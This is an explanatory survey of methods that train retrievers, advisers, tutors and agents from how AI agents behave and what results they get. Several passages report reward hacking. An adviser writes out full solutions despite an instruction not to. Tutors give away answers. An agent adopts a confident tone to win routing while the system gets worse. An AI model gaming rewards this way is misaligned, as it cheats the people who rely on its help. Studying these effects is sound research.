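| Agent | No LRAT training | Incorrect trajectories | Correct trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 9.0% | 10.7% | 11.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 38.2% | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.6% |

Training on failed searches produced between 61% and 77% of the gain from training on successful ones. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result for anyone with unlabelled logs. An agent can choose sensible documents and still get the final answer wrong, and those choices remain useful as training data.

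The filter in step 4 was less selective than its description suggests. On BrowseComp-Plus, where people have marked which documents contain evidence, it kept 97.2% of the evidence documents that the agent opened, but also 74.8% of the other documents it opened. Measured against these human labels, the filter's Youden's J is 1 − 0.028 − 0.748 = 0.22. If 50 of 100 opened documents were evidence, the filter would keep about 49 of them and 37 of the others, raising the share of evidence from 50% to 57%.

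Zhou and colleagues reply that a document outside the official evidence can still help an agent, for instance by ruling out a candidate. That is surely true of some of the 74.8%, though nobody has measured how many. The filter may also have removed few pairs from the training set. The 26,482 successful trajectories contain about 94,700 openings, so if 91,713 pairs were left after filtering, the filter removed at most about 3% of them.

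The same weakness appeared when Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to programming in *CodeGrep*. They mined 67,074 trajectories of coding agents for files that an agent had opened and then reasoned about, and used LRAT's weight formula to discard weak cases. Their judge model accepted too many marginal files, and senior engineers had to check the evaluation set by hand. The training labels also included the files changed by the known correct fix, so again they did not come from the agents' behaviour alone. With the resulting retriever, a coding agent fixed 27.0% of 500 software issues, up from 25.8%, and used 19% fewer tokens on the ones it fixed. The gain was six issues, so the saving in tokens is the more convincing result.

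### Does unopened mean rejected?

People tend to click results near the top of the page, so a result that nobody clicked may have gone unseen. This position bias makes it risky to treat unclicked results as negative examples. Search engineers have therefore used cautious rules, such as counting a result as rejected only if the user skipped it and clicked something lower down.

An agent receives all ten snippets in its input. To test whether rank still matters, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the results and recorded which ranks the agent opened. Its choices were spread fairly evenly across the ranks, while human clicks in the 2008 study they used for comparison clustered at the top. They concluded that the agent had considered and rejected the documents it didn't open.

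Shuffling is the right test because better documents also tend to rank higher in ordinary logs. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) shows how much raw logs can overstate the effect of rank. GPT-5.4 cited documents at rank 1 in 85.1% of cases and documents at rank 5 in 42.8%, a gap of 42.3 points. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two documents that supported the same fact and changed nothing else, the effect was 7.9 points in the main experiment and zero in a second one. The study measured which documents the model cited, not which it opened, but the same problem applies to logs of opened documents.

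The shuffling test covered only one agent with one retriever, but some later evidence agrees with it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that position bias was low in most language models and stronger in people when the options came in random order. *EcoGEO* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 did not prefer the top rank, though position did affect which pages it opened. On one set of tasks, the agent opened an inserted page 31.2% of the time at rank 1 and 42.2% at rank 5, and the pattern was similar in shopping tasks.

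Order can also affect what an agent does with the documents it opens. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models three search results, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one made nine of the models 7.6 to 66 points more likely to adopt the wrong answer. Missing responses left the tenth model's result unclear. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it had opened the right document. The experiment measured the models' answers more than which documents they opened, and it used documents that contradict each other, so it doesn't refute the shuffling test. Still, it would be unwise to assume that every agent is unaffected by rank, and a developer could cheaply repeat the shuffling test for each new one.

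### Documents the agent comes back to

Timing is a bigger problem for the rule than rank. An agent searching for museums in Vienna might pass over a page about one museum, then open it two searches later after learning that the museum stays open late. LRAT would already have recorded the page as a negative for the earlier query.

A page that the agent found useful can also be counted as a negative in a later search. The agent has little reason to reopen a page it has already read, but as Zhou and colleagues write their rule, every result except the document just opened counts as a negative. Chen and colleagues found that 54.9% of the documents opened in LRAT's released trajectories turned up again in a later search, often at the very top. From the eighth search onwards, on average only 3.9 of the ten results were new. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that agents also often return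 to earlier queries, probably when they are stuck in long loops.

Chen and colleagues designed their own retriever, ITER, around this history. They collected new trajectories from the same agent with a modified search tool. The tool filled the ten places with documents the agent hadn't yet received and listed repeats separately by title. They kept 20,893 trajectories with correct answers, which gave 67,934 positive pairs. In 26.7% of those pairs, the agent had opened a document that an earlier search had returned.

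This figure is the share of useful documents that the agent opened late. The share of unopened documents that were useful must be far smaller, because the agent never opens most of what it receives. The modified tool may also have encouraged late openings by keeping a list of earlier results in front of the agent. Even so, 18,138 delayed openings are too many to dismiss as accidents.

ITER divides the negatives into three kinds and gives each a different weight.

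| Negative | What the agent had done | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Opened it before this search and found it useful | 3.0 |
| Hard | Opened it before this search and found it unhelpful | 1.0 |
| Weak | Received it in this search and never opened it at any point | 0.3 |

The weight multiplies the negative's term in the loss. With a positive at 0.60 and a single negative at 0.58, the loss is 0.74 if the negative is redundant and 0.10 if it is weak. Training therefore penalizes redundant documents much more than weak negatives, whose value is unknown. Documents that appeared only in earlier searches and were never opened get no label.

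Besides the latest query, the retriever receives the original question, the agent's earlier queries and the reasoning that led to the latest one. Without this context, it could not detect when a relevant document repeats information the agent already has.

ITER beat LRAT in all twelve comparisons, across six agents and the same two benchmarks. The average gain was about five points on each, ranging from 1.7 to 11.0 points. The results for Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus show where the improvement came from:

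| Retriever | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LRAT | 43.7% |
| ITER's labels, latest query only | 45.3% |
| ITER's full input, no redundant negatives | 43.5% |
| ITER's full input and all its labels | 49.2% |

The new labels and the extra input added 5.5 points together but little separately, presumably because a retriever can learn to avoid repeats only if its input includes what the agent has already searched for. On InfoSeek-Eval, the whole gain came from the extra input. The score was 72.0% with only the latest query, the same as LRAT's, and 79.0% with the full input and no redundant negatives, which is only slightly above BM25's 77.3%.

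More history wasn't always better. Adding the text of opened documents to the question and the list of queries lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score from 45.7% to 42.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this text pulls the retriever towards the documents that the labels train it to avoid.

They also compared a larger version of ITER with AgentIR, a retriever of the same size trained with documents already known to contain the answers. AgentIR found 5.7 percentage points more of the evidence on average, but agents using ITER answered more questions correctly in seven of twelve comparisons. Training on labels from behaviour worked nearly as well here as training on labels from an answer key, although ITER's training still relied on checked answers to choose its trajectories.

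### Learning from where the agent stops

*Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) uses logs from an existing question-answering service, without an answer key or a judge model. Its basic method treats the last document an agent retrieved before answering as the positive example, on the reasoning that an agent stops searching when it has what it needs.

The stopping document often lacks the right evidence. Four people checked 1,000 of these documents, and in 26% of them, fewer than three of the four found the right evidence. Training on stopping documents still improved retrieval. The team adapted a retriever called BGE-base using 2,197 examples, then tested it on 542 later questions for which people had marked the supporting documents. The share of those supporting documents that appeared in the top 20 results rose from 72.2% to 76.9%.

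A fuller version also uses the order of the search. It assumes that each document is somewhat more useful than the one before, and penalises the retriever if a document doesn't score higher than the one before by a set margin. The margin is multiplied by 0.7 with each step back from the end. In a path of four documents, the fourth has to score at least 0.1 above the third, the third at least 0.07 above the second, and the second at least 0.049 above the first.

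This raised the overall figure to 78.0%. Most of the gain came from searches in which the agent had gone through four or more documents. The figure for those searches rose from 46.7% to 52.3% with stopping documents alone, and to 55.4% when order was added. Shuffling the earlier documents lowered the result by 3.2 points, so their order carried some information. The assumption behind using order is doubtful for questions that need several facts, because the first document may be as necessary as the last. Comparing only neighbouring documents limits this problem.

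The paper's most useful comparison may be with a much cruder method, which pairs each query the agent wrote with the document it got back, regardless of where the agent stopped. This method already reached 75.9%, so adapting the retriever to the agent's queries and documents was enough for 3.7 of the 5.8 points. Training on the stopping documents instead added 1.0 point, and the fuller version, which includes the earlier documents and their order, added the last 1.1. Shah and Ozgur measured whether the retriever found the right documents, but they didn't test whether an agent would then answer more questions correctly. The flat result for AgentCPM-Explore shows that this is a separate matter.

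### Can the loop run by itself?

Search engines have long benefited from a data flywheel, in which users' clicks improve the engine and the better engine attracts more use. Zhou and colleagues simulated this process for agents. In each round, Tongyi-DeepResearch worked through 10,000 sampled questions with the current retriever, and the team then updated the retriever on the new trajectories for the next round. The agent's success rate and the share of evidence it found both rose steadily across rounds.

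The simulation was an easier setting than a live service would be. The same agent produced the data and was used in the evaluation, so the results can't show whether the retriever was improving for agents in general or only for that one. The questions also came from a single dataset, whereas users' questions change over time. Shah and Ozgur did test such a change by training on one three-month period and evaluating on the next, but they made only one update.

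Another limit of this kind of loop is that an agent can only react to documents the retriever returns. If a useful document never makes the top ten, the agent can't open or refuse it, so later rounds have no data for correcting the omission. ITER's modified search tool helps a little by replacing repeated documents with new ones from further down the ranking. Shah and Ozgur accept that if a service stops retrieving whole classes of evidence, developers can't fix the problem using its logs and have to collect new data or change the service.

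## How is a model trained on whether the agent after it succeeds?

A log records only what an agent did with the outputs it received. A developer who can run the agent can instead give it several different outputs at the same point in a task, let it finish from each one, and reward the upstream model for the outputs that led to success. The reward depends only on the final result, so the developer doesn't have to work out what an unopened document or a retry meant. The developer does need a way to check that result, usually an answer key.

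Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, built a system of this kind called Caddie. Its upstream model is an adviser, which reads what an agent has done so far and writes a short analysis with suggestions for what to do next. Training works like this:

1. The agent starts a task, and the training program pauses it at a random step.
2. The adviser reads the record up to that step and writes G different pieces of advice.
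3. For each piece of advice, the program returns the agent to the same step, adds the advice to its input and lets it run to the end of the task. It does this N times.
4. Each piece of advice gets a reward equal to the share of its runs that succeeded.
5. The program compares the G rewards and updates the adviser's weights. The agent is frozen, so its own weights never change.

The reward for the i-th piece of advice is:

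Rᵢ = (1/N) · Σ R(i, n)

where R(i, n) is 1 if the n-th run with that advice succeeded and 0 if it failed. The program then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that advice did than the others from the same step:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the adviser writes four pieces of advice, the agent runs once with each, and only the first run succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. The first piece of advice gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training makes every token of the first piece more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all four runs had succeeded, or all had failed, the rewards would be equal and the program would discard the group.

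The main experiments used 16 pieces of advice and ran the agent once with each, which is a noisy test. Suppose one piece of advice gives the agent a 60% chance of success and another gives it 40%. With one run each, only the better advice leads to success 36% of the time, only the worse advice does 16% of the time, and they tie the remaining 48%. Many comparisons are therefore useless or wrong, but the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by more than two to one. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried five runs per piece of advice and got similar final results, so they kept the single run, which takes less computation.

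Freezing the agent keeps the comparison fair because the same agent receives every piece of advice. It also stops the two models from adjusting to each other. Without freezing, for instance, they could develop their own wording, or the agent could become easier to satisfy.

### What the advice was worth

The adviser and the agent both started as Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The team trained a separate adviser for each of three settings. In two of them, the agent answered questions from MuSiQue, which require linking two to four facts. It searched 20 supplied passages in one setting and all of Wikipedia in the other. In the third, it played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In the tests, the agent could ask for advice up to three times per task and decided when to ask. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed.

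| Agent and task | No adviser | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 21.56% | 23.25% | 46.88% |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with Wikipedia | 10.38% | 16.06% | 21.13% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.79% | 20.24% | 49.72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 46.63% | 45.31% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 38.56% | 34.44% | 51.00% |
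| Kimi K3, MuSiQue with Wikipedia | 20.06% | 19.75% | 26.25% |

The untrained adviser is the same model before training, and its second opinion helped little except on the Wikipedia questions. The results for Kimi K3, a much stronger open model, are the most surprising because the adviser had trained only with the small Qwen agent. Transfer was weaker elsewhere, with the two larger Qwen models each gaining less than a point on the Wikipedia questions.

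Some of the MuSiQue gains may come from how the answers are phrased. An answer counts as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring punctuation, capitalization and articles. An adviser that learned to encourage short, conventional answers would raise the score without improving the research behind them.

An adviser also seems to work best with the agent it was trained with. When the team trained the small agent directly on the supplied-passage questions, it reached 49.69%, slightly better than the original agent with its adviser. Adding the existing adviser to this improved agent raised its score by only two points, while a new adviser trained with the improved agent raised it to 63.56%. Presumably, much of what the first adviser had learned was how to correct mistakes that the improved agent no longer made.

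A mismatch between adviser and agent could also explain the worst transfer result. On DeepDive, a set of hard web-research questions, the adviser from the supplied-passage setting lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 48.83% to 44.53%. The drop could easily be chance, since the test had only 64 questions, and the adviser from the Wikipedia setting left the same agent's rate almost unchanged at 49.80%. But the agents needed different help. The small one tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions for further searches, while the larger one tended to keep searching after it had the answer and benefited most from advice to stop. An adviser that has learned to encourage more searching could easily distract the larger agent.

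Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, used a very similar reward to steer commercial models whose weights are not available. Their method, Advisor Models, dates from 2025 and scores advice by the agent's whole response, whereas Caddie compares several continuations from the same midpoint. An adviser trained with the cheap GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on only 25 test cases. Another cut the average number of steps Gemini 3 Pro took on coding tasks from 31.7 to 26.3 without lowering the share it solved. Before training, the tax adviser's bad advice lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%.

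Asawa and colleagues also trained advisers to learn preferences that the prompt never mentioned, such as how long a review each named user wanted. The trained adviser scored 0.94 out of 1. It could learn these preferences only because the reward depended on them.

### When the adviser does the work itself

Polezhaev and colleagues found that the method can go wrong on step-by-step maths problems, where the adviser already has all the information it needs to answer. After a few hundred training steps, the adviser increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to copy.

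The reward encourages the adviser to give full solutions instead of hints. Suppose a good hint leads the agent to the right answer 70% of the time, while the adviser can solve 80% of the problems itself and the agent copies any solution it receives. Hints earn 0.7 on average and full solutions earn 0.8, so training favours full solutions. No hint can earn more than a correct solution that the agent always copies, which receives the maximum reward of 1. The system then trains a problem solver in a roundabout way, and the adviser may have learned nothing that would help another agent with a different kind of task.

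To discourage copying, they use tasks in which the agent must gather missing information with tools. They accept that this doesn't rule out copying, and some of their examples come close to it. The adviser was instructed not to complete the task. Yet in one DeepDive example it gave the agent the exact title to return as the final answer, though the agent had already found that title, so the advice mostly amounted to "stop searching". In several customer-service examples, it named the function to call and the values to enter. An instruction in the prompt is weak protection when the reward encourages the adviser to ignore it.

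Copying does no harm if the developer only wants correct answers. It ruins a tutor. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained tutors with a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the student. An earlier tutoring system had tested its student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, which made giving away the answer the easiest way to earn reward. Macina and colleagues changed the test. Their student gets a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and a placeholder replaces everything the tutor wrote. The student can use only what it wrote itself. The learning gain, when there is one, is:

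gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

where "before" and "after" are the shares of attempts that the student gets right. A student who improves from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

A judge model also enforces two pass-or-fail rules. The tutor must not state anything false, and it must not give away the solution, which includes leaving the student only a trivial last step. A conversation that breaks either rule is penalized, regardless of what the student learned.

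The prohibition turned out to be necessary. A four-billion-parameter tutor trained with both rules still handed over the solution in 31% of conversations, and without them the share rose to 61%. The student's gain hardly changed, falling from 0.25 to 0.23. Hiding the tutor's words had made giving the answer away pointless, but doing so still wasn't penalized, so training didn't remove the habit. This comparison rests on one training run per version.

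The test also missed the benefit of independent work, because it measured learning after a single problem and that benefit appears only over a longer period. As a result, the largest tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether.

### Learning from whatever happens next

Caddie needs an environment that the developer can reset, so that 16 runs can start from the same point. A live service gets only one continuation from each point and often has no check on the final result. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model while it is in use, on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's reply, a tool's output, an error message or a change on the screen. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's computer. The training system collects its interactions and updates the model in the background.

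The system extracts two kinds of information. The first, the evaluative signal, measures how good the action was. A judge model reads the action and what followed it, then votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. An action should get +1 if a software test then passes, and −1 if the user has to repeat a request. The reward doesn't show what to change about the action.

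The directive signal fills that gap when the next message contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", rather than only a comment like "Thanks, looks good". The judge condenses the correction into a short hint, and the system adds it to the original prompt. The system then calculates the probabilities that the same model, given the hint, assigns to various tokens at each point in its old reply. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint closer to these, so that next time it is more likely to check the file unprompted.

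Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model had a 5% probability of starting its reply with a command to open the file, and the hint raises this to 40%. The difference in log-probability is ln(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08. In the personal-agent experiments, the system capped this difference at 1 because a few extreme tokens can otherwise dominate an update and destabilise training. When choosing between candidate hints, it favoured those with more overlap between the model's likely tokens with and without the hint, because a hint that would make the model write something completely different is harder to learn from.

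The combined loss for each token is:

L = w₁ · L(vote) + w₂ · L(correction)

L(vote) is the GRPO loss based on the judge's vote, and L(correction) measures the gap between the model with and without the hint. Both weights are 1 by default. If the judge finds no correction, only L(vote) contributes.

In the main test, the language model Qwen3-32B played three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each user had a preference that they never mentioned in the opening message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to the user to satisfy that preference three times in a row.

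| Method | One model learning from all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and corrections | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes about the user | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly beat using either alone. When each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than keeping notes with Mem0. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, which works if their preferences are compatible. Users who want opposite things from the same model might slow each other down.

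The preferences were also unusually easy to learn. The student wanted no bold text or numbered lists, the assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". A simple program could check all three, and none concerns whether the work is correct. The simulated student asked for a revision whenever a reply fell short, whereas most of the real users in Wang, Geng and colleagues' study gave no feedback.

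For agents that use tools, Wang and colleagues added the judge's votes on each step to a reward for the final outcome. This raised the score on maths problems with tools from 0.19 to 0.25, and on graphical interface tasks, which were the same ones the model had trained on, from 0.31 to 0.33. Step-by-step votes are most useful in long tasks, where it is hard to tell from the final result which of 30 actions went wrong.

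### Why the gains can fade

Ten sessions are enough to pick up a preference, but they can't show whether a model stays good after months of such training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran the process for much longer. A model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and each morning it took the same exam, with scores out of 100. Kongsilp kept the rest of the process largely the same and varied the judge. These are the average scores after 14 days:

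| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, which a fixed rule read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The model that judged its own work reached 55 after a week, then lost most of the improvement. For a simulated year, Kongsilp also followed five models that judged themselves with the help of the user's comments. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, compared with 61 for a model that learned from true outcomes.

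Kongsilp then tried a separate frozen model that judged each attempt only from the user's reaction. The main difficulty was that simulated users who reacted as people do would often thank the agent for trying and leave without buying anything. One version of the judge classified these polite farewells as approval. Three of the five models that relied on it fell to a score of 3 or lower after a single night, having learned from between one and three such failed attempts.

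In a later version, the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict and ignored it if not. Four of the five models trained this way scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to those that learned from true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were wrong. The stricter judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when true outcomes were used. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but some models in an earlier experiment held their gains for two weeks on even fewer, so the cause is still unknown.

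Over the first two weeks, models whose lessons included more failures ended with lower scores. The rank correlation across 97 runs was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Kongsilp points out that this figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since every model starts from about the same level. Among the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of them ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

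Reading the user's reaction correctly doesn't help if the user is mistaken. Kongsilp showed this with τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which a simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database behind it. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after it had charged the wrong card or missed part of a request. The judge correctly recognised their thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After learning from the judge's verdicts, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of exam tasks, down from 23%. The customers' mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because the same model also fell to 13% when it learned from true outcomes. Most of the training examples in that case concerned airline bookings, and the model got worse at other kinds of task.

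These are very small models learning a narrow skill. Nearly all the improvement in WebShop came from learning to complete a purchase, and "collapse" meant that the model stopped buying anything. A larger model with subtler skills may not fail so abruptly. But the problem with the τ²-bench customers doesn't depend on model size. A downstream agent that receives a plausible figure it can't verify is in the same position as those customers.

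### Who earned the reward?

So far only one model has been learning. In a pipeline like the one for the Vienna museums, a developer may want to train both the model that writes the query and the model that writes the answer, but only the final answer gets a reward. Deciding how much of that reward each model should receive is called credit assignment.

Rewards alone can't show how much each agent contributed to a system's success. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves this with a simple example. Two agents each produce an answer that is right half the time. One system always uses the first agent's answer, and another always uses the second's. Both systems earn a reward half the time, so their reward records look alike, even though the first agent's answer determines the reward in one system and has no effect in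 the other. A developer who also records what each agent wrote alongside each reward can tell the systems apart.

Two simple rules for assigning reward are common. Under shared reward, every agent receives the system's reward. Under winner-take-all, only the agent whose answer the system used receives it. Winner-take-all rewards agents for being chosen, although it sounds fairer than shared reward.

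Ben-Gal and Tong give an example with two agents and a router, a program that chooses which agent's answer to use. The router uses agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Agent 1's marginal contribution is the system's average reward minus the average reward it would get if agent 1 were removed and the router always used agent 2's answer.

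| Who is right | System's average reward | Agent 1's average pay under winner-take-all | Agent 1's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1 adds nothing, because agent 2 would have given a right answer anyway, but winner-take-all still gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.8. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 does damage by being available, but winner-take-all doesn't penalize it.

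Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. During training, agent 1 starts to write in a more confident tone. It is still right 60% of the time, but the router now picks it 90% of the time instead of 80%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's average reward | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 | −0.03 |
| Agent 1's pay under winner-take-all | 0.48 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
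| Agent 2's pay under winner-take-all | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Agent 1's marginal contribution | 0.66 − 0.90 = −0.24 | 0.63 − 0.90 = −0.27 | −0.03 |

Winner-take-all rewards agent 1 for the confident tone even though the system gets worse. Agent 1 gains 0.06 while the system loses 0.03, and the difference of 0.09 equals what agent 2 lost. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, the error in a winner-take-all update equals the reward that an agent takes from its competitors. The error disappears if the router ignores what the agents write, because then no agent can take work from another by changing its tone.

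Shared reward would also discourage the confident tone, since the system's reward falls by the same 0.03. Its weakness is noise. Each agent's reward goes up and down with the luck of all the others, so it takes many examples to find out which of its own outputs helped. Marginal contribution reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline:

X₁ = G − B₁

Marginal contribution rewards agent 1 with G − B₁, where G is the system's reward and the baseline B₁ is an estimate of what that reward would have been without agent 1. B₁ must not depend on what agent 1 wrote, so that subtracting it lowers the reward for all of agent 1's possible outputs equally and doesn't change which of them training favours on average. Marginal contribution therefore has the same training objective as shared reward, and its only possible advantage is steadier training.

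The advantage of marginal contribution over shared reward grew with the number of agents. Ben-Gal and Tong trained small Llama models on school maths problems. With three agents, marginal contribution made no measurable difference. With nine, agents trained on marginal contribution did better than matching agents trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, four of ten agents trained on shared reward ended up clearly worse than before training, while none of those trained on marginal contribution did. Winner-take-all came close to marginal contribution, but the router in this experiment chose at random, which removed winner-take-all's bias. In eight small systems with routers that responded to the answers, winner-take-all ended below shared reward every time.

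Estimating the baseline can add noise. One method corrects for the answers that the router never used by dividing by the probability of choosing them. Once a router is confident, some of those probabilities are tiny, which made the estimates about 15 times as noisy as shared reward. A simpler estimate without the division was less noisy than shared reward, but it didn't lead to better training with three agents.

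In a pipeline, the models usually need each other. A search query is useless if nothing reads the results, and a reader without results has nothing to work with. Suppose each model scores 0 alone and the two score 1 together. The query writer then contributes 0 without the reader and 1 with it. No fixed pair of numbers can describe the two models' value, because both numbers would have to be 0 and still add up to 1.

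Removing one model from such a pipeline would break it, so Ben-Gal and Tong instead compare the model's actual output with its usual ones. For the Vienna question, the value of a query is the pipeline's expected reward with that query, minus its average expected reward over all the queries the model might have written. Caddie estimates something very similar when it takes the reward for a piece of advice and subtracts the average for 16 pieces of advice from the same step. Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments covered only routers, so we don't yet know how well this works when several models in a pipeline learn at once. It would also take a lot of compute if each model needed its own 16 reruns.

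## What have API services and tool makers learned from automated users?

Most companies that build on language models can't change a model's weights, so they can't use the training methods described so far. They can still use software's reactions to make simpler changes, such as sending requests to a different server or rewriting the tool descriptions that agents read.

### The same model on different servers

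Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. When a customer asks OpenRouter for such a model, OpenRouter chooses among several hosts, the companies that run the model on their own machines. Identical weights should give identical results, but as Clark explained in *Provider Variance* (2025), running a model at scale is complicated and the results differ in practice.

According to *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), OpenRouter traces most problems with tool calls to parsers. A host's parser may not yet read a new model's tool-call format correctly, so hosts differ most in the weeks after a release. People often blame quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, but OpenRouter found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on tool calls.

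Auto Exacto is OpenRouter's response, launched in March 2026. It applies by default to every request that includes tools, and it works like this:

1. For each host of a model, OpenRouter measures how fast it produces tokens, how often its tool calls are faulty, and how it scores on two benchmarks. One is the airline part of τ²-bench, the customer-service test that Kongsilp used, and the other consists of graduate-level science questions.
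2. OpenRouter flags any host that does unusually badly on one of these measures by the standards for that model.
3. Flagged hosts go to the back of the queue, and hosts with too little traffic to judge go in the middle. Within each group, the usual criteria such as price decide the order.
4. OpenRouter repeats the calculation about every five minutes.

Oliva compared the new ordering with the old one, which favoured cheap hosts:

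| Model | Fall in tool-call error rate | Airline benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 88% | Consistent with the developer's own service |
| GLM-4.7 | 80% | Consistent with the developer's own service |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36% (from 5.6% to 3.5%) | 53% → 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16% | 69% → 74% |

For the two GLM models, the error rate fell from about 8% of requests to about 1%. If an agent's task takes 20 such requests and errors occur independently, the chance of finishing without an error rises from 19% to 82%.

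These are the company's own figures, and they cover only about two days, from the evening of 10 March to the announcement on 12 March. They are also a simple before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain the difference, such as a host fixing its parser in those two days or customers sending easier requests.

Sending requests to different hosts can lower a model's average error rate even if no host improves. Suppose half of the requests go to host A, where 15% have errors, and half to host B, where 1% do. The average is 8%, and sending everything to B would lower it to 1%. But if A had more errors only because its customers use more complicated tools, those errors would move to B with the customers' requests. Oliva acknowledges that hosts serve very different customers, which is why OpenRouter also runs benchmarks. Randomly assigning requests to the old and new ordering would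 have shown whether the new ordering caused the gain. Even so, a sudden fall from 8% to 1% is hard to explain by chance or an easier mix of requests.

### What counts as an error

In OpenRouter's documentation, the error rate covers malformed JSON, wrong or missing tool names, and arguments that don't match the customer's schema. If the customer's token limit cuts off the last call, that call doesn't count against the host.

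All of these checks concern form, so a valid call that cancels the wrong passenger's flight still passes.

The error rate can also miss the parser faults that Oliva describes. If a host's parser doesn't recognise a call, the call comes out as ordinary text, leaving no structured call to check. OpenRouter records some of these cases but leaves them out of the error rate, so a host that loses calls can look better than one that garbles them. The host test in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* covers this gap by also measuring whether the model calls a tool when it should. OpenRouter relies on its airline benchmark, which checks the final state of the booking database and so penalises both lost and wrong calls.

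The two kinds of check seem to measure different things, because DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest fall in errors but the largest reported gain on the benchmark. The router ranks hosts partly by that benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on tasks unrelated to airlines.

When reordering switches an agent to a different host in the middle of a task, it loses the savings from caching, which covers most of the agent's input. OpenRouter advises customers who care most about caching to turn Auto Exacto off.

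### Rewriting what the agent reads

An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, which a programmer usually wrote for other programmers. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that "fetches the year a particular scientific work was published". Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" and the call failed. When the description specified the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and got the answer.

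The team trained a small model to write better descriptions:

1. They collected 5,576 working tools from ToolBench, a public collection of web services, and set 4,585 aside for testing.
2. A language model invented 2,189 tasks for the other 991 tools. An agent attempted the tasks, and the team saved its successes and failures.
3. A language model rewrote each description, first by following general guidelines and then by adding rules drawn from the failures, such as which formats a field accepts.
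4. The team trained Qwen3-4B to turn the original descriptions into the improved ones. Early in training, most examples included a summary of the agent's runs with the tool. Later, most left it out.

The last step is meant to prepare the writer for new tools, which no agent has used yet. For these tools, the writer has only the original description and the list of parameters.

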